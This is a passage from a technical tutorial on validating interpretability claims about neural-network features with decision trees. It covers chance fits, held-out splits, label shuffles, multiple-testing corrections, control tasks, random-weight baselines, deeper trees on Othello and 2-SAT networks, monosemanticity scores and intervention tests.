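Rare features are more likely to get a good fit by chance, even in a large dataset. Suppose a feature fires on only ten inputs. An unrelated descriptor that is true of 80% of all inputs has an 11% chance of being true of all ten. If the list has 50 such descriptors, about five will reach a P(descriptor given firing) of 1.00 and pass the 0.95 threshold for a "high precision" feature.

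### Noise, tuning and the wrong target

A misleading score can come from noise in the sample, from tuning on the test data, or from measuring something other than the network.

Each of the 22 descriptors that fit by chance is right only half the time on new inputs, so testing on a few more inputs usually rules them all out. With a held-out set of three more inputs of each kind, there is a 29% chance that at least one of the 22 fits perfectly again. With ten of each kind, the chance is about 2 in 100,000.

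Tuning on the held-out data can also inflate the reported score. Suppose a researcher tries seven firing cut-offs, three tree depths and two descriptor lists, scores all 42 versions on the same 100 held-out inputs, and reports the best. If every version is guessing and their errors are independent, the best will typically score about 0.61 instead of 0.50. Real versions resemble one another, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the reported score is still too high.

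No amount of new data removes the third fault. In the chess study by Karvonen and colleagues, the features that tracked only the position in the text would predict unmoved pieces just as well in new games. Such a score mostly reflects chess records and the choice of descriptors, and a network that had learned nothing about chess could achieve it.

### Controls for noise and tuning

1. **Divide the data three ways.** The researcher fits trees on a training set, chooses the cut-off, depth and descriptor list on a validation set, and scores the final choice once on a test set. Each game or document stays whole. With a 60/20/20 division, the running example has about 120, 40 and 40 firing inputs in the three sets. If the researcher changes anything after seeing the test score, the test set has become a second validation set, and an honest score needs fresh data.

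In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) used a stricter version. They studied networks that solve physics equations and developed their analysis on six equations. Before training networks on the held-out equations, they stored a timestamped record of five predictions and the scoring rules. All five predictions held.

2. **Shuffle the labels.** The researcher randomly reassigns the "on" and "off" labels among the inputs, repeats the whole search, including any tuning, and records the best score. After B shuffles, the p-value is

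   *p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels) / (B + 1)*

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this formula. The smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.01 for 100 shuffles. The full list of descriptors is searched after each shuffle, so the comparison already accounts for their number and overlap. For the feature with three firing and three silent inputs, nearly every shuffle would also produce a perfect fit, so p would be close to 1.

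Shuffling single inputs is too weak a test when neighbouring inputs resemble each other. Patil and colleagues found that every physical quantity they tried passed it easily, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that the quantities share with the activations. For board games, exchanging whole sequences of labels between games of similar length is a better test.

3. **Correct for the number of tests.** The shuffles above allow for 700 descriptors but not for 6,900 features. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes about 0.000007 for 6,900 features. Reaching that by shuffling would take about 138,000 shuffles per feature.

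For a single descriptor that splits the inputs evenly, the p-value of a perfect fit is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose which n of the 2n inputs fire. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 700 tests, a perfect fit needs at least nine inputs that fire and nine that don't. For all 4.83 million pairs, it needs at least 16 of each.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and often suits a large survey better. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the k smallest. It is meant to keep false findings to 5% of those accepted, on average.

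4. **Put an interval around the precision.** On the test set, A would be true on about 50 inputs and the feature would fire on 36 of them. The precision is 0.72, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.83. If a tree makes k positive calls and all are right, the lower end of the interval is the precision at which k correct calls in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time, or 0.025^(1/k). That is 0.29 for three calls, 0.69 for ten and 0.83 for twenty. A claim that precision is above 0.95 needs 72 correct calls without an error.

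The last two steps measure different things, so a tiny p-value doesn't make a descriptor a good name for the feature. Suppose a descriptor is true on 250 inputs, including 20 of the 200 on which the feature fires. An overlap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million times, yet the F1 is only 0.09.

The same arithmetic applies when people or language models judge the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, asked people to pick the one passage in five on which a feature did not fire, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each of the 56 features had 10 to 20 trials on average. If all 56 were meaningless and each had ten trials, about seven would score at least 40% by luck. The average accuracy was 65%, so guessing can't explain the overall result, but a single feature's score is quite uncertain.

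### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a separate worry, that a probe may do well by memorising the answers. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, using a set of 45 tags.

Hewitt and Liang built the control task by giving every distinct word a random tag, drawn at roughly the frequencies of the real tags. Each word kept its tag in every sentence. The tags carry no information about grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

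| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The neural-network probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but learned most of the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also distinguishes layers with similar accuracy. ELMo's second layer beat the untrained layers by 0.3 points in accuracy but by 10.8 in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained layers relied more on the identity of each word.

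A control task is a harder test than shuffled labels. If the labels are shuffled input by input, a probe can learn nothing that helps on new inputs, so its held-out score falls to chance. In a control task, each word keeps the same random tag in new sentences, so a probe that can memorise words scores well on held-out data too.

Later researchers changed both the labels and the score. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) randomly shuffles the answers ten times and averages the results. For numerical answers, it reports the share of the control task's error that the real probe removes, because a difference in raw errors is hard to interpret.

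*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for probes that predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to success. Activations from earlier positions lead to success more often, so one control gives each position a single random label to test how much a probe could gain from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the second control, by an average of 0.284 in area under the curve for one model and 0.263 for the other.

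There are doubts about what selectivity measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective probe in the comparison. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone, since the activations may contain information that makes the random labels easy to learn. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That may be true, but high selectivity doesn't show that training put the property there, because the untrained layers in the table had a selectivity of 20.6.

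A single threshold can't memorise thousands of words, so a control task for a one-split tree mainly tests whether the search over descriptors finds good fits by chance. In Othello, a researcher could randomly label each move number "on" or "off", matching the feature's firing rate, and look for the descriptor that best predicts those labels. If that descriptor's F1 is close to the best F1 for the real feature, descriptors that merely track the stage of the game could explain much of the real score.

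### The same procedure on an untrained network

The most direct control for the third fault is to repeat the whole study on a network with the same design but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software, without a correction for multiple tests, found regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

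*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports similar results for BERT, another early language model. In a version with random weights, some summaries of the activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05. A correction for multiple tests should remove those correlations. It would not remove a second result, in which linear probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same probes on 100 randomly reset copies.

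Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on sparse autoencoders, in work that later appeared as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the normal trained network;
- two networks with new random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones, one of which kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens);
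- the network as it was before training;
- a control that used the trained weights but replaced the embedding of every token with fresh noise, so that no word looked the same twice.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, then tried to use the explanation to tell whether the feature fired on highlighted tokens in other passages. Scores for trained and random networks were similar across model sizes, and only the noise control scored near chance.

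Heap and colleagues were able to separate the trained networks from the random ones with a different measure, which calculated how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In the trained networks the spread grew in later layers, where some features fired on many different words and still had good explanations. In the random networks it stayed low, and features typically fired on one or a few tokens. For example, a feature in one random network fired on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders".

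The descriptor "the token is 'Christian'" would probably predict that feature almost perfectly. A one-split tree can therefore have an F1 near 1.00 on a network that has learned nothing, so a high score reported without a baseline is not evidence that the network learned something.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature's activation depended on fixed random weights and a learned threshold. The best single feature for a concept predicted it with 0.65 accuracy, compared with 0.70 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.50 for guessing. They conclude that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

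This luck differs from that behind the 22 perfect fits because held-out data would not expose it. A random direction that happens to line up with information in a trained network will predict the concept on new inputs as well. The closest match to a normal autoencoder, which scored 0.88 for interpretability compared with 0.90, was also not fully random. Its directions started at random but could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which leaves considerable room to learn.

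To apply the control to one-split trees, a researcher records the activations of several untrained networks on the same inputs, trains a new autoencoder on each, and repeats the search with the same descriptors and tuning. Features in different networks don't correspond to one another, so the researcher compares each descriptor's best score in the trained network with its best scores in the untrained ones. Patil and colleagues required the trained network's score to exceed the 95th percentile of scores from its comparison networks, which included untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. The best feature met this threshold for 13 of 25 physical quantities.

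### Features that survive random weights

A feature can be real even if a random network has one like it. Every occurrence of "Christian" enters the network as the same vector, and random layers can preserve much of the difference between that vector and others. It is therefore correct to say that the feature fires on "Christian", but the claim that the network learned to detect the word lacks support.

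*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, but the other layers also contain the information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The paper recommends reporting how much the trained network adds to the random one's score. For example, a probe that predicted the locations of places from a Pythia model's embeddings reached an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

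A network can learn a task well and still have features that do no better than the baseline. Patil and colleagues trained networks to solve the heat equation, which they did with an error of 0.1%. One feature followed the curvature of the solution with a correlation of 0.80, but features from the comparison networks did as well. The solution is so smooth that almost any network of that shape contains a similar feature.

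The baseline is most informative when the descriptor is hard to read directly from the input. For instance, when the input is a list of chess moves, working out which piece is on a square can require following the whole game. This is consistent with the gap in coverage between trained and untrained networks, which is wide for chess but small for explanations of language-model features. If a descriptor concerns only the current token, a random network may well match the trained one, and the comparison then provides little information about either.

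## When one split is too few

A low one-split score may only mean that the feature's rule has more than one condition, in which case a deeper tree can find it. But a tree with enough splits can also fit a feature that none of the listed descriptors explains, so a high score from a deep tree needs further checking.

### Rules that one split cannot express

Suppose P and Q are independent descriptors, each true on half of the inputs, and a feature fires only when both are true, which is a quarter of the time. A split on P puts all the firing inputs on one side, but they make up only half of that side, because Q is false on the rest. Whichever label that leaf gets, the tree's accuracy is 0.75, the same as always answering "off". With a second split, on Q, the tree classifies every input correctly.

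If the feature fires when exactly one of P and Q is true, one split does no better than chance. The feature fires on half of the inputs where P is true and half of those where P is false, so splitting on P gives two leaves with the same mix of firing and non-firing inputs as the whole dataset.

| The feature fires when | Share firing | Share firing in each leaf of the best split | Gini impurity removed | Tree depth needed |
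|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q are both true | 25% | 50% and 0% | 33% | 2 |
| P or Q or both are true | 75% | 100% and 50% | 33% | 2 |
| P or Q is true, but not both | 50% | 50% and 50% | 0% | 2 |
| P, Q and R are all true | 12.5% | 25% and 0% | 14% | 3 |
| At least two of P, Q and R are true | 50% | 75% and 25% | 25% | 3 |

Much deeper trees can also miss the "but not both" rule. Most software grows a tree one split at a time, and at the first split neither P nor Q reduces impurity. With 700 descriptors, an irrelevant one will probably look slightly better by chance, so the software will split on it instead, and the same thing can happen at the next level. Searching all 244,650 pairs of descriptors avoids the problem, and each pair needs only a table with four counts.

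In Othello, "mine" switches between black and white each turn. This rule, which made the linear probe fail, is of this kind. A tree that can split only on "the disc is black" and "black is to move" needs two levels to express it, and the first split does not help on its own. If "mine" is on the list, one split is enough.

Graded features cause a different problem. In the earlier chemistry example, where activation rose in a straight line with molecular weight, a one-split regression tree had an R² of 0.75. A tree of depth d can cut the range into 2ᵈ equal parts, which gives an R² of 1 − 1/4ᵈ, or 0.94 at depth two and 0.98 at depth three. But the depth-three tree is a list of eight weight ranges and their average activations, which is a worse explanation than "the activation rises by 1 for every 10 units of weight".

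When the tree predicts a descriptor from activations, one split also fails if the information is spread over many features. Suppose ten features each fire on a different tenth of the cases where a descriptor is true, and never fire otherwise. Each feature alone has a recall of 0.10. A tree can catch every case only by testing the features one after another, to a depth of ten, while a linear probe can do it with ten equal weights. The tree is better for the "but not both" rule, which a tree of depth two represents exactly and no weighted sum of P and Q can capture.

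### Deeper trees on Othello features

Zhang's study of Othello on a 6 by 6 board shows how much extra tree depth can help. It covers features from sparse autoencoders and from transcoders. A transcoder is a model trained to replace one step of a network's computation, here the MLP. The MLP is a small sub-network in each layer that processes every position in the sequence separately. The transcoder takes the MLP's input and approximates its output using a few active features from a large dictionary. Autoencoder features describe the information present at a point in the network, while transcoder features describe what the MLP computes.

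Zhang trained one model of each kind for each of the six layers. The original network, trained on random games, chose legal moves 99.62% of the time. With the replacement models, it still did so 99.3% to 99.6% of the time. Zhang therefore argues that poor training of these models can't explain why some features have no simple rule. This is reasonable, but the models were trained to preserve the network's predictions, with no separate objective to match its activations, so they may compute the same moves somewhat differently.

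The descriptors, about 700 yes-or-no properties, included the contents of each square (both by colour and from the mover's point of view), the discs just flipped, the last six moves, and which squares had been played. Less direct descriptors included the directions of the flips, the stage of the game, the number of legal moves, and the state of the corners and edges. Zhang left out descriptors of strategy because the network was trained only on random play.

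For each feature, Zhang fitted trees with depths from one to ten to a balanced sample of firing and silent inputs. Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99 on validation data, or the tree with the highest F1 if none reached 0.99. Because the sample was balanced, the scores would be lower at natural firing rates.

| Network layer | Transcoder features tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | Autoencoder features tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
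|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 617 | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 714 | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 663 | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 351 | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 460 | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 (last) | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43.3% |

At the 0.99 threshold, the share of well-explained features falls steadily from the first layer to the last. Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple facts about the game and later ones hold more complex combinations. At the 0.90 threshold the trend mostly disappears, and for transcoders layer 5 does better than layers 2, 3 and 4. Large trees account for much of this difference. A tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves, and Zhang describes most of the layer 5 trees above 0.90 as moderate fits that people can't really understand.

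The features that matter most for accuracy are no easier to explain. Zhang removed the least active transcoder features from each layer until accuracy began to fall. Of the features that remained, 150 of 291 in layer 0 had an F1 above 0.99, compared with only 2 of 800 in layer 5.

### From one condition to eight

Most trees with an F1 above 0.99 had a depth of four or less, and some needed only one split. One example is the tree for the autoencoder feature described earlier, with the rule "the sequence does not contain position 8". Layer 2 has a one-split rule for position 16 and layer 3 has one for position 27, both with an F1 of 1.000, so these rules are not limited to the first layer. In layer 4, a transcoder feature with the rule "position 8 holds an opponent's disc" has an F1 of 0.959. Because this is below 0.99, the procedure would have chosen a deeper tree if any had scored higher.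 Extra depth evidently didn't help.

Zhang lists one feature at depth one with the rule "the sequence does not contain position 27 and does not contain position 22". A single split can't join two conditions unless a descriptor in the list already combines them. Zhang lists another feature with a rule of the same form at depth two, so the depth-one label is probably a mistake.

Other rules are longer but still readable. A transcoder feature in layer 2 fires when all four corners are occupied and three edges are full. A tree of about depth four captures this rule with an F1 of 0.993. The feature has 29 duplicates, so the percentages in the table partly reflect repeated counts of the same rule. In layer 1, a feature fires when the board has at least 28 discs and the player has fewer than three legal moves (F1 of 0.959). In the game Zhang examined, its activation rose from 0.9 at move 27 to 11.0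 at move 32, but the tree does not capture this increase. By layer 4, about three quarters of the interpretable transcoder features needed a tree of depth five to ten.

Zhang suggests that many unexplained features in layer 4 compute which discs a move would flip. A move is legal if, in at least one of eight directions, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs ends at one of the mover's own. This is awkward to express with a tree that tests individual squares, because the tree has to cover lines of different lengths in every direction. With descriptors such as "a move here would flip discs to the left", each direction would take one split.

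### Missing descriptors or weak trees?

To find out why some features had no good tree, Zhang compared each tree with a random forest, which is 100 trees that vote on the answer. A forest is usually more accurate but far too large to read. If the forest succeeds and the tree fails, the descriptors contain enough information but the tree was too weak to use it. If both fail, Zhang concludes that the list of descriptors lacks the right one.

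| Which model had an F1 above 0.90 | Transcoder features | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Only the forest | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% |
| Only the single tree | 2.7% | 2.0% |

Zhang takes these results to mean that missing descriptors are the main obstacle and that a more powerful classifier would add little. The autoencoder results support this, but for transcoder features the two causes are about equally common.

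The categories are also less clear-cut than they look. A forest grows its trees one split at a time, so it can fail on a "but not both" rule even when P and Q are on the list. Both models would also fail on a feature that fires unreliably. One layer 4 feature had an F1 of 0.889 with the tree and 1.000 with the forest, and Zhang found that its rule joins at least four conditions. A tree of depth ten can easily represent four conditions, but this feature had only 50 firing examples, so a shortage of data may explain the tree's lower score.

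The exact percentages also deserve some caution, because a single tree exceeded 0.90 for about 72% of autoencoder features in this comparison but only 50% in the layer-by-layer results. The two analyses must have differed in their samples or tree-fitting methods.

Zhang also changed feature activations during a single 32-move game to see whether the network's predictions would follow the rules. In one of six experiments, swapping the activations of the layer 0 features for "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18" made the network predict as if 18 had been played. The probability of a move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In layer 4, switching off nine features related to an opponent's disc on position 8 raised the probability of a move legal only without that disc from 0.02% to 7.37%. The same change in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect.

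The deepest tree in the six experiments had depth eight and predicted when a layer 1 feature fired with an F1 of 0.991, using past moves, the board and recent flips. Surprisingly, switching the feature off at one step raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%, so at that step the feature was making the network's predictions worse. A tree can predict very accurately when a feature fires without showing how its firing affects the network's predictions. Zhang selected the features and moves for all six experiments, so they can't show how often such effects occur.

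### Small trees in a network that solves logic problems

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, fitted trees using a nearly ideal list of descriptors. They trained a two-layer network on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ is true or x₃ is false", and the network has to determine whether any assignment of true and false to the five variables satisfies all ten. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

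Only 34 neurons in the last MLP had a noticeable effect on the answer. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, and Palumbo and colleagues suspected that the neurons were checking them. They fitted decision trees to predict whether a neuron's activation exceeded 0.5 from 32 features, each recording whether one assignment satisfies the formula. Trees with four leaves predicted the neurons fairly well, and larger trees were not significantly better, so the researchers stopped at four. For one neuron they also show a one-split tree, with two leaves, and a tree of unlimited size.

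The four-leaf trees were compared with a simpler kind of rule, in which a neuron fires if any assignment in a given set satisfies the formula. The trees can also include negative conditions, such as "this assignment does not satisfy the formula", and some neurons did become less active when a particular assignment satisfied the formula.

| | Four-leaf trees | "Any of these assignments" rules |
|---|---|---|
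| Formulas on which at least one of the 34 neurons differed from its rule | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Formulas on which using the rules in place of the neurons changed the network's answer | 1.3% | 0.3% |

These figures are upper limits from 95% confidence intervals. The trees described the neurons much better, but the simpler rules preserved the network's answers slightly better. One possible reason is that an "any of these" rule can fire only if some assignment satisfies the formula, so it never leads to an unsatisfiable formula being classified as satisfiable, whereas a tree with negative conditions might.

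The yes-or-no rules also left out how strongly a neuron fired. When a rule predicted firing, Palumbo and colleagues set the neuron's activation to 2, although they counted anything above 0.5 as firing. Without this boost, using the trees changed the answer on about 25% of formulas. Several weakly active neurons can together push the network towards "satisfiable". A rule that predicts only "on" or "off" loses that information, and a larger tree for the same yes-or-no label would not recover it.

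### One feature or many

When the tree predicts a descriptor from activations, each new split can bring in another feature. Adding features to a linear probe is a simpler way to test whether information about the descriptor is concentrated in one feature. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons in 2023, using probes that could each draw on at most k neurons.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with sparse autoencoder features. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and used the activations of two language models at the last token of each text. For each task, they ranked the features by the difference between their average activations on positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on the top k, for k from 1 to 128. The competing methods used the ordinary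 activations and included a dense linear probe, which gives each activation a weight.

The probes performed better with more features, and Kantamneni and colleagues settled on 16 when they wanted people to be able to read the probes and 128 when they wanted the best scores. Even these probes rarely beat the competing methods. For a fair comparison, the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. The probes didn't help with scarce data, rare positives, noisy labels or unfamiliar inputs either.

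A gap between a single feature and a dense probe has at least two possible explanations. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoder may have lost some of it. Fitting a linear probe to all of the autoencoder's features helps distinguish them. If that probe matches the dense one, the information is spread out rather than lost. The ranking by average difference can also miss the best single feature because, unlike a one-split tree, it favours features with large activations.

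Several of the tasks did have one very good feature. For example, one feature detected whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room" with an area under the curve of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, this fell to 0.64, because the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. It was closer to a feature for the English words "living room". Another feature distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with an area under the curve of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space.

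Extra features sometimes made the probe worse on new kinds of input. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the features in eight-feature probes by relevance to the task, then removed the less relevant ones. On the altered test sets, the probe with only the top feature had a higher area under the curve than the full probe on two of three tasks, by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. For the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, they concluded that the probe needed all eight features.

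Their grammar task is the clearest example of a larger probe fitting the wrong thing. One feature appeared to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences it fired on were ungrammatical even though the dataset labelled them grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the dataset's labels. Overall, the single feature, a probe with 128 features and a dense probe were about equally accurate on the corrected labels. But where the original label was wrong, the single feature did best and the dense probe did worst. The larger probes had probably learned some of the labelling mistakes.

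### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) combine one-split and deeper trees in a single number with three parts, the Feature Monosemanticity Score. They start with texts labelled for a concept, such as toxicity, and use sparse autoencoder feature activations as the tree's variables.

1. Fit a tree by Gini impurity. Its first split identifies the best single feature, and the accuracy of that split alone is the capacity, *a₀*.
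2. Remove that feature, fit again, and record the accuracy of the new first split, *a₁*. The local score is *2(a₀ − a₁)*. It is 1 if accuracy drops from 1 to 0.5, which is chance on balanced data.
3. Let the original tree grow deeper and record its accuracy at each stage. The global score is 1 minus the average gain over *a₀*.

The full score is:

*score = a₀ × (local + global) / 2*

The example code for *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* fits a separate tree at each depth, starting from one, until test accuracy reaches 0.999 or the depth equals the number of features. A tree of depth three can split on as many as seven features, so a tree's depth is not the same as the number of features it uses.

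One published autoencoder had a capacity of 0.75, a local score of 0.10, a global score of 0.79 and a full score of 0.34. Removing the best feature therefore lowered accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.70, and deeper trees were a good deal more accurate than a single split.

Härle and colleagues also trained a guided autoencoder, which uses labels during training to tie a chosen feature to each concept. The table gives averages for toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information.

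| | Capacity | Local score | Global score | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Guided autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

On average, the ordinary autoencoder needed 41 features to match the accuracy of one guided feature. For concepts such as usernames and telephone numbers, it needed more than 750. Guided features naturally do better on the concepts they were trained to detect, but these results still show that an ordinary autoencoder can spread a concept people regard as simple across hundreds of features.

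The full score is harder to interpret than its parts. Suppose the labels are balanced and the activations contain no information about the concept. Capacity is then 0.5 and the local score is 0, but the global score is a perfect 1 because deeper trees don't help either. The full score is 0.25, almost the same as the ordinary autoencoder's 0.27, even though that autoencoder's best features reached an average accuracy of 0.70, clearly better than chance.

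Duplicates also distort the score. If two features both match a concept perfectly, removing one changes nothing, so the local score is 0 and the full score is only 0.5. The feature in Zhang's study with 29 duplicates would lose half its score this way. Features that partly match a concept have a similar effect. After Härle and colleagues removed the guided feature for Shakespearean style, other features that fired on words such as "shall" could still detect much of that style.

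The name is somewhat misleading too, because the score tests whether a concept has one feature, not whether a feature has one meaning. If the test data had no Korean, a feature that fired on both toxic text and Korean text would not score lower for firing on Korean. The score also requires labels for every concept. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes an alternative that does not.

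### Deciding when to stop

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that a unit has a single meaning only if it corresponds to one variable that matters in the network's computation, and if breaking it down further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The second condition suggests a rule for adding splits to a tree. An added split helps explain the feature if it improves the score on held-out data and its condition belongs in a short description of the feature. Otherwise, the tree is only fitting the data.

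The number of "on" leaves is a better guide to the length of that description than the tree's depth. A tree of depth four with one "on" leaf can be written as one sentence with four conditions. With eight "on" leaves, it takes eight such sentences, which may mean that the feature has several meanings or that the right descriptor is missing.

In the running example, descriptor A is true on 250 inputs and the feature fires on 180 of them, which gives an F1 of 0.80. Suppose a second descriptor, H, is true on 175 of those 180 inputs and on only 5 of the other 70. The rule "A and H" then has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.88, so the F1 rises to 0.92. If the gain is similar on held-out data, the second split improves the explanation, because A alone was too broad.

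The new rule misses 25 firings. Suppose the software adds ten more "on" leaves, each containing two of these firings and no silent inputs. The training F1 rises to 0.975, but a leaf with two cases could easily be a coincidence. On new inputs, most of these leaves will probably contain few firings or none, and the F1 will fall back to about 0.92 or lower, so the tree should stop at two splits.

Before accepting a deeper tree, it is worth checking whether its splits follow a pattern. If they cut the same variable at 200, 300 and 400, the feature is probably graded, and a plot of its activation against that variable will describe it better. If they test one corner of the board after another, the list of descriptors may be missing "a corner is occupied". A descriptor written to fit a particular tree needs to be tested on fresh data.

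## Testing whether the network uses what the tree names

A tree can predict a feature's firing perfectly even if the feature has no effect on the network's output. Suppose the feature in the running example is a neuron, and we set all its outgoing weights to zero. It still fires on the same 200 inputs, so descriptor A keeps its precision and recall, but later layers no longer receive its signal. The scores compare the feature only with the input, so they don't measure whether the network uses it.

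More often, a feature has some effect, but not the one its label suggests. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues found a case of this among the four neurons whose trees best matched the descriptor "the disc on G2 was just flipped". The neurons' outgoing weights suggest that two of them add "G2 is the opponent's" to the network's internal record of the board, and that the other two do something else related to G2.

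*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls a signal decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, and steerable if editing it changes the model's actions accordingly. *From States to Dynamics* makes a similar distinction. Its linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves in OthelloGPT, but the paper leaves causal claims to future work.

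Researchers can test whether the network uses a feature by changing the input, changing the feature, or replacing the feature with the tree's prediction. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before it.

### Changing the input

The simplest test is to change the input so that the descriptor goes from true to false while everything else stays the same. The feature should stop firing if the label is right, and the output should also change if the network uses the feature.

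In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Huang and Zuo ran this test on agents that learned by trial and reward. One agent played blackjack and received only its own total, the dealer's visible card, and whether it held an ace that could count as 11. The researchers matched each neuron with a logical formula of up to five conditions. Neuron 28 matched "the total is 17 to 21", with an intersection over union of 0.92.

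When the agent had a total of 20 against a dealer's 9, neuron 28 had an activation of 2.04 and the agent stuck, taking no more cards. When the researchers changed the total to 14, the activation fell to −1.03 and the agent took a card. Two other neurons, one for low totals and one for strong dealer cards, also switched off as expected, and the agent's action changed each time. In a game about landing a spacecraft, changing the craft's horizontal position switched off a neuron and changed which engine the agent fired.

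Jiang and colleagues conclude that the relationships are causal. The tests support the labels, because changing the total changed the neuron's activation, but they are much weaker evidence that the neuron influences the action. Any competent player sticks on 20 and takes a card on 14, so the action would probably have changed even if neuron 28 had no effect. The other 63 neurons in its layer could also respond to the new total.

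The connection weights allow a rough check. Each unit of neuron 28's activation adds 0.371 to the value of sticking and 0.157 to the value of taking a card. If the network sets negative activations to zero, as is common, switching the neuron off would reduce the advantage of sticking by about 0.44. Whether that could change the decision depends on the whole gap between the two values.

The control for an input test is a change of the same size that leaves the descriptor true. In blackjack, lowering the player's total from 18 to 14 should switch neuron 28 off, while lowering it from 21 to 17 should not. Both changes must keep the dealer's card, the ace and any rival descriptor fixed. The disagreement tests described earlier help find such inputs.

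Researchers often cannot change only the property the tree names. In OthelloGPT, for example, they cannot change one disc without changing the moves that led to it. In such cases, they have to intervene inside the network.

### Removing or setting the feature

The second test keeps the input fixed and changes the feature's activation while the network runs. For a neuron, researchers can set the activation to zero, to its average, or to the value it has on another input. For a sparse autoencoder feature, they can subtract its contribution (its activation times its direction) from the network's activations. The input and weights stay the same, so any difference in the output must come from this edit.

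Zero is a normal value for a sparse autoencoder feature, but some neurons are rarely near zero, and the network may respond strangely if they are set to it. Using the neuron's value from another input avoids much of this problem. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, illustrate the method with a model that correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". They run the sentence again but give one neuron the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to 2001.

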